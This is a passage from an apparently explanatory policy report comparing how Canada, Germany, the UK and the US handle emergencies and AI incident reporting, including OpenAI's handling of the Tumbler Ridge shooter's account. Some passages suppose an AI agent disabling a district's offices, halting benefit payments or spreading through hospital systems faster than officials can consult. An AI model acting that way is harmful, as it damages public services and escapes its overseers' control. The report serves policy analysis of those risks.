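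In April 2020, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau consulted the premiers about using Canada's Emergencies Act for COVID-19. They opposed it, and he did not go ahead. In February 2022, he used the act's separate provisions on public order against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, although several premiers objected. The Federal Court ruled in 2024 that the declaration had been unreasonable, and an appeal court agreed in January 2026. The emergency had lasted nine days and ended long before either ruling, so an AI company could not count on a court to stop a mistaken federal order in time.

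### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at a home and six at the secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for violent content in June 2025 and banned it. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. The shooter later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

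OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. The premier's office said that company representatives had met a provincial official the day after the attack to discuss a possible Canadian office, and had not mentioned the account. The public learned about the account from *The Wall Street Journal* ten days after the shooting.

The responses came from several directions:

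- **The police:** The RCMP, a federal force that British Columbia hires as its provincial police, ran the criminal investigation.
- **The province:** Premier David Eby called for a national rule on when AI companies must alert the police, and pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to apologise to the town. Altman did so in April.
- **The federal government:** Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and warned that he might legislate.

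OpenAI then loosened its test for referring users to the police and promised the RCMP a direct contact. It said it would have reported the account under the new test.

The main dispute is over whether OpenAI should have made that judgment alone. Police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns from it and later returned them. OpenAI could not have known this, and officers might have seen more significance in a report than its staff had seen in the conversations. Nobody can say whether police would have prevented the attack. A much lower threshold for reporting would send police to the homes of people who were writing crime novels or venting anger, and some frightened users might stop talking about violent thoughts.

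Neither level of government had a law that settled the question. A federal bill that would have required companies to tell a minister about serious harm from high-impact AI systems died in January 2025, and no equivalent appears to have replaced it. SB 53 would not have helped either, since eight deaths are far below its threshold for a catastrophe. Local police are also a better recipient than an emergency office for a report about a threat from one user.

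### Germany

Germany's constitution leaves peacetime disaster protection to the 16 states (Länder), which pass most of the work to districts and large cities. The head of the district usually declares the disaster and leads the response. Two federal offices, the Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), mostly advise and assist. The BSI handles cyber defence.

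On 6 July 2021, staff in Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district of about 160,000 people in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, discovered that ransomware had encrypted their computers. The district could no longer pay welfare benefits or register cars in the usual way. On 9 July it declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack. The declaration let it make decisions faster and bring in outside help. Specialists from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and a few soldiers from the armed forces' cyber command worked on the network, but the district stayed in charge and refused to pay the ransom.

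The disaster declaration lasted 207 days, until 31 January 2022, far longer than Colorado's transport department took to restore most of its systems in 2018. A declaration can outlast the worst of an outage, so its length is a poor measure of how fast technicians worked. Still, the small district had to rebuild almost everything at once, and declaring a disaster could not increase the number of technicians.

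The case is a useful precedent because it involved no fire or flood. A German district could probably declare a disaster on the same basis if an AI agent disabled its offices. It would then have authority over its own staff and services but very little over a developer in San Francisco.

If a disaster threatens more than one Land (state), Germany's federal government can deploy federal police and soldiers and tell Länder to lend police to one another. It must end these measures if the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the Länder, demands it. The Länder can therefore collectively end a deployment, which American governors cannot do.

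The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice signed by OpenAI and several other developers sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone has died. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES judged to be below California's threshold.

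GovAI also points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident. A more immediate problem for a district like Anhalt-Bitterfeld is that nobody has a clear duty to pass the report down from Brussels to a federal agency, then to the Land, then to the district. The district would also depend on Brussels for the most direct remedy, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

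### The United Kingdom

Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires police, fire services, councils and health bodies to assess risks, plan for emergencies and warn the public. In a crisis, senior staff from these bodies meet in a coordinating group, which a police officer often chairs. Part 2 lets UK ministers make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament.

The act's definition of an emergency suits AI incidents better than the American definition of a major disaster. It covers serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI agent that stopped benefit payments across the country could therefore cause an emergency under the act without doing any physical damage.

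Ministers could use emergency regulations to order a company in Britain to shut down a model or to take property, with or without compensation. They would have to show that existing laws were too slow or too weak, and Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days. No government has used this power; during COVID-19, ministers chose public health laws and a new act instead.

The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each share these duties with the UK government differently. Scottish and Welsh ministers oversee emergency planning by most local responders in their nations. In Northern Ireland, the planning duties bind only a few bodies, such as the police, and the rest follow the devolved government's own framework. UK ministers must consult the devolved government before making emergency regulations that affect its nation, unless the matter is too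 urgent. They must also appoint a coordinator for each nation the regulations cover.

The UK's central government keeps control of telecommunications, internet services and national security, although Northern Ireland's assembly can legislate on telecommunications with its consent. The lists of reserved powers do not name AI, but a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents would probably have to come from Westminster because it would touch so many reserved subjects. The Scottish government could still set rules for an AI tool in a Scottish hospital, since health is devolved.

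The pandemic showed how far the UK's nations can diverge. In May 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson changed his message for England from "stay at home" to "stay alert", while the other three governments kept telling people to stay at home. This was confusing but workable, because each government had its own health powers. Different rules in each nation would be harder to apply to an AI model. Scotland, for example, could not easily keep one switched off while England used it.

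The UK has no law that requires frontier developers to report incidents. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI rules. Scottish and Welsh ministers receive some cyber reports, because regulations from 2018 require large health bodies to report serious disruptions to them within 72 hours. However, those reports come from the victim, which may not know that an AI model is involved.

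### How the United States differs

Canada and the UK have stronger consultation requirements than the United States. An American president who declares an emergency without a governor's request must consult the affected governors if practicable, but that declaration mainly releases aid. The Canadian and British duties also apply before ministers give binding orders to people and companies. Britain's exception for urgent cases makes sense for AI, because an agent could spread during an hour of phone calls. Canada would be wise to rehearse a consultation that takes minutes.

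The four countries also have fewer subnational AI laws. Those that exist, such as Ontario's 2024 law on how its public bodies use AI, tend to cover public services. A province or Land has less reason to regulate frontier developers because most of them are in California, and it has more influence over a foreign company through a national or European law than through its own.

Companies that report incidents to a single recipient don't have to meet three sets of deadlines, as they will in the United States from January. But regional governments then depend on that recipient to warn them. Most American states also depend on others for warnings, because they have no reporting law of their own.

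Australia has yet to write its law, so it could avoid this problem. Its bill could require the new regulator to alert, within a set time, any state whose systems might be at risk. The states would still send the ambulances if another AI agent got into a hospital's systems, and alerting them would add little to the regulator's work.
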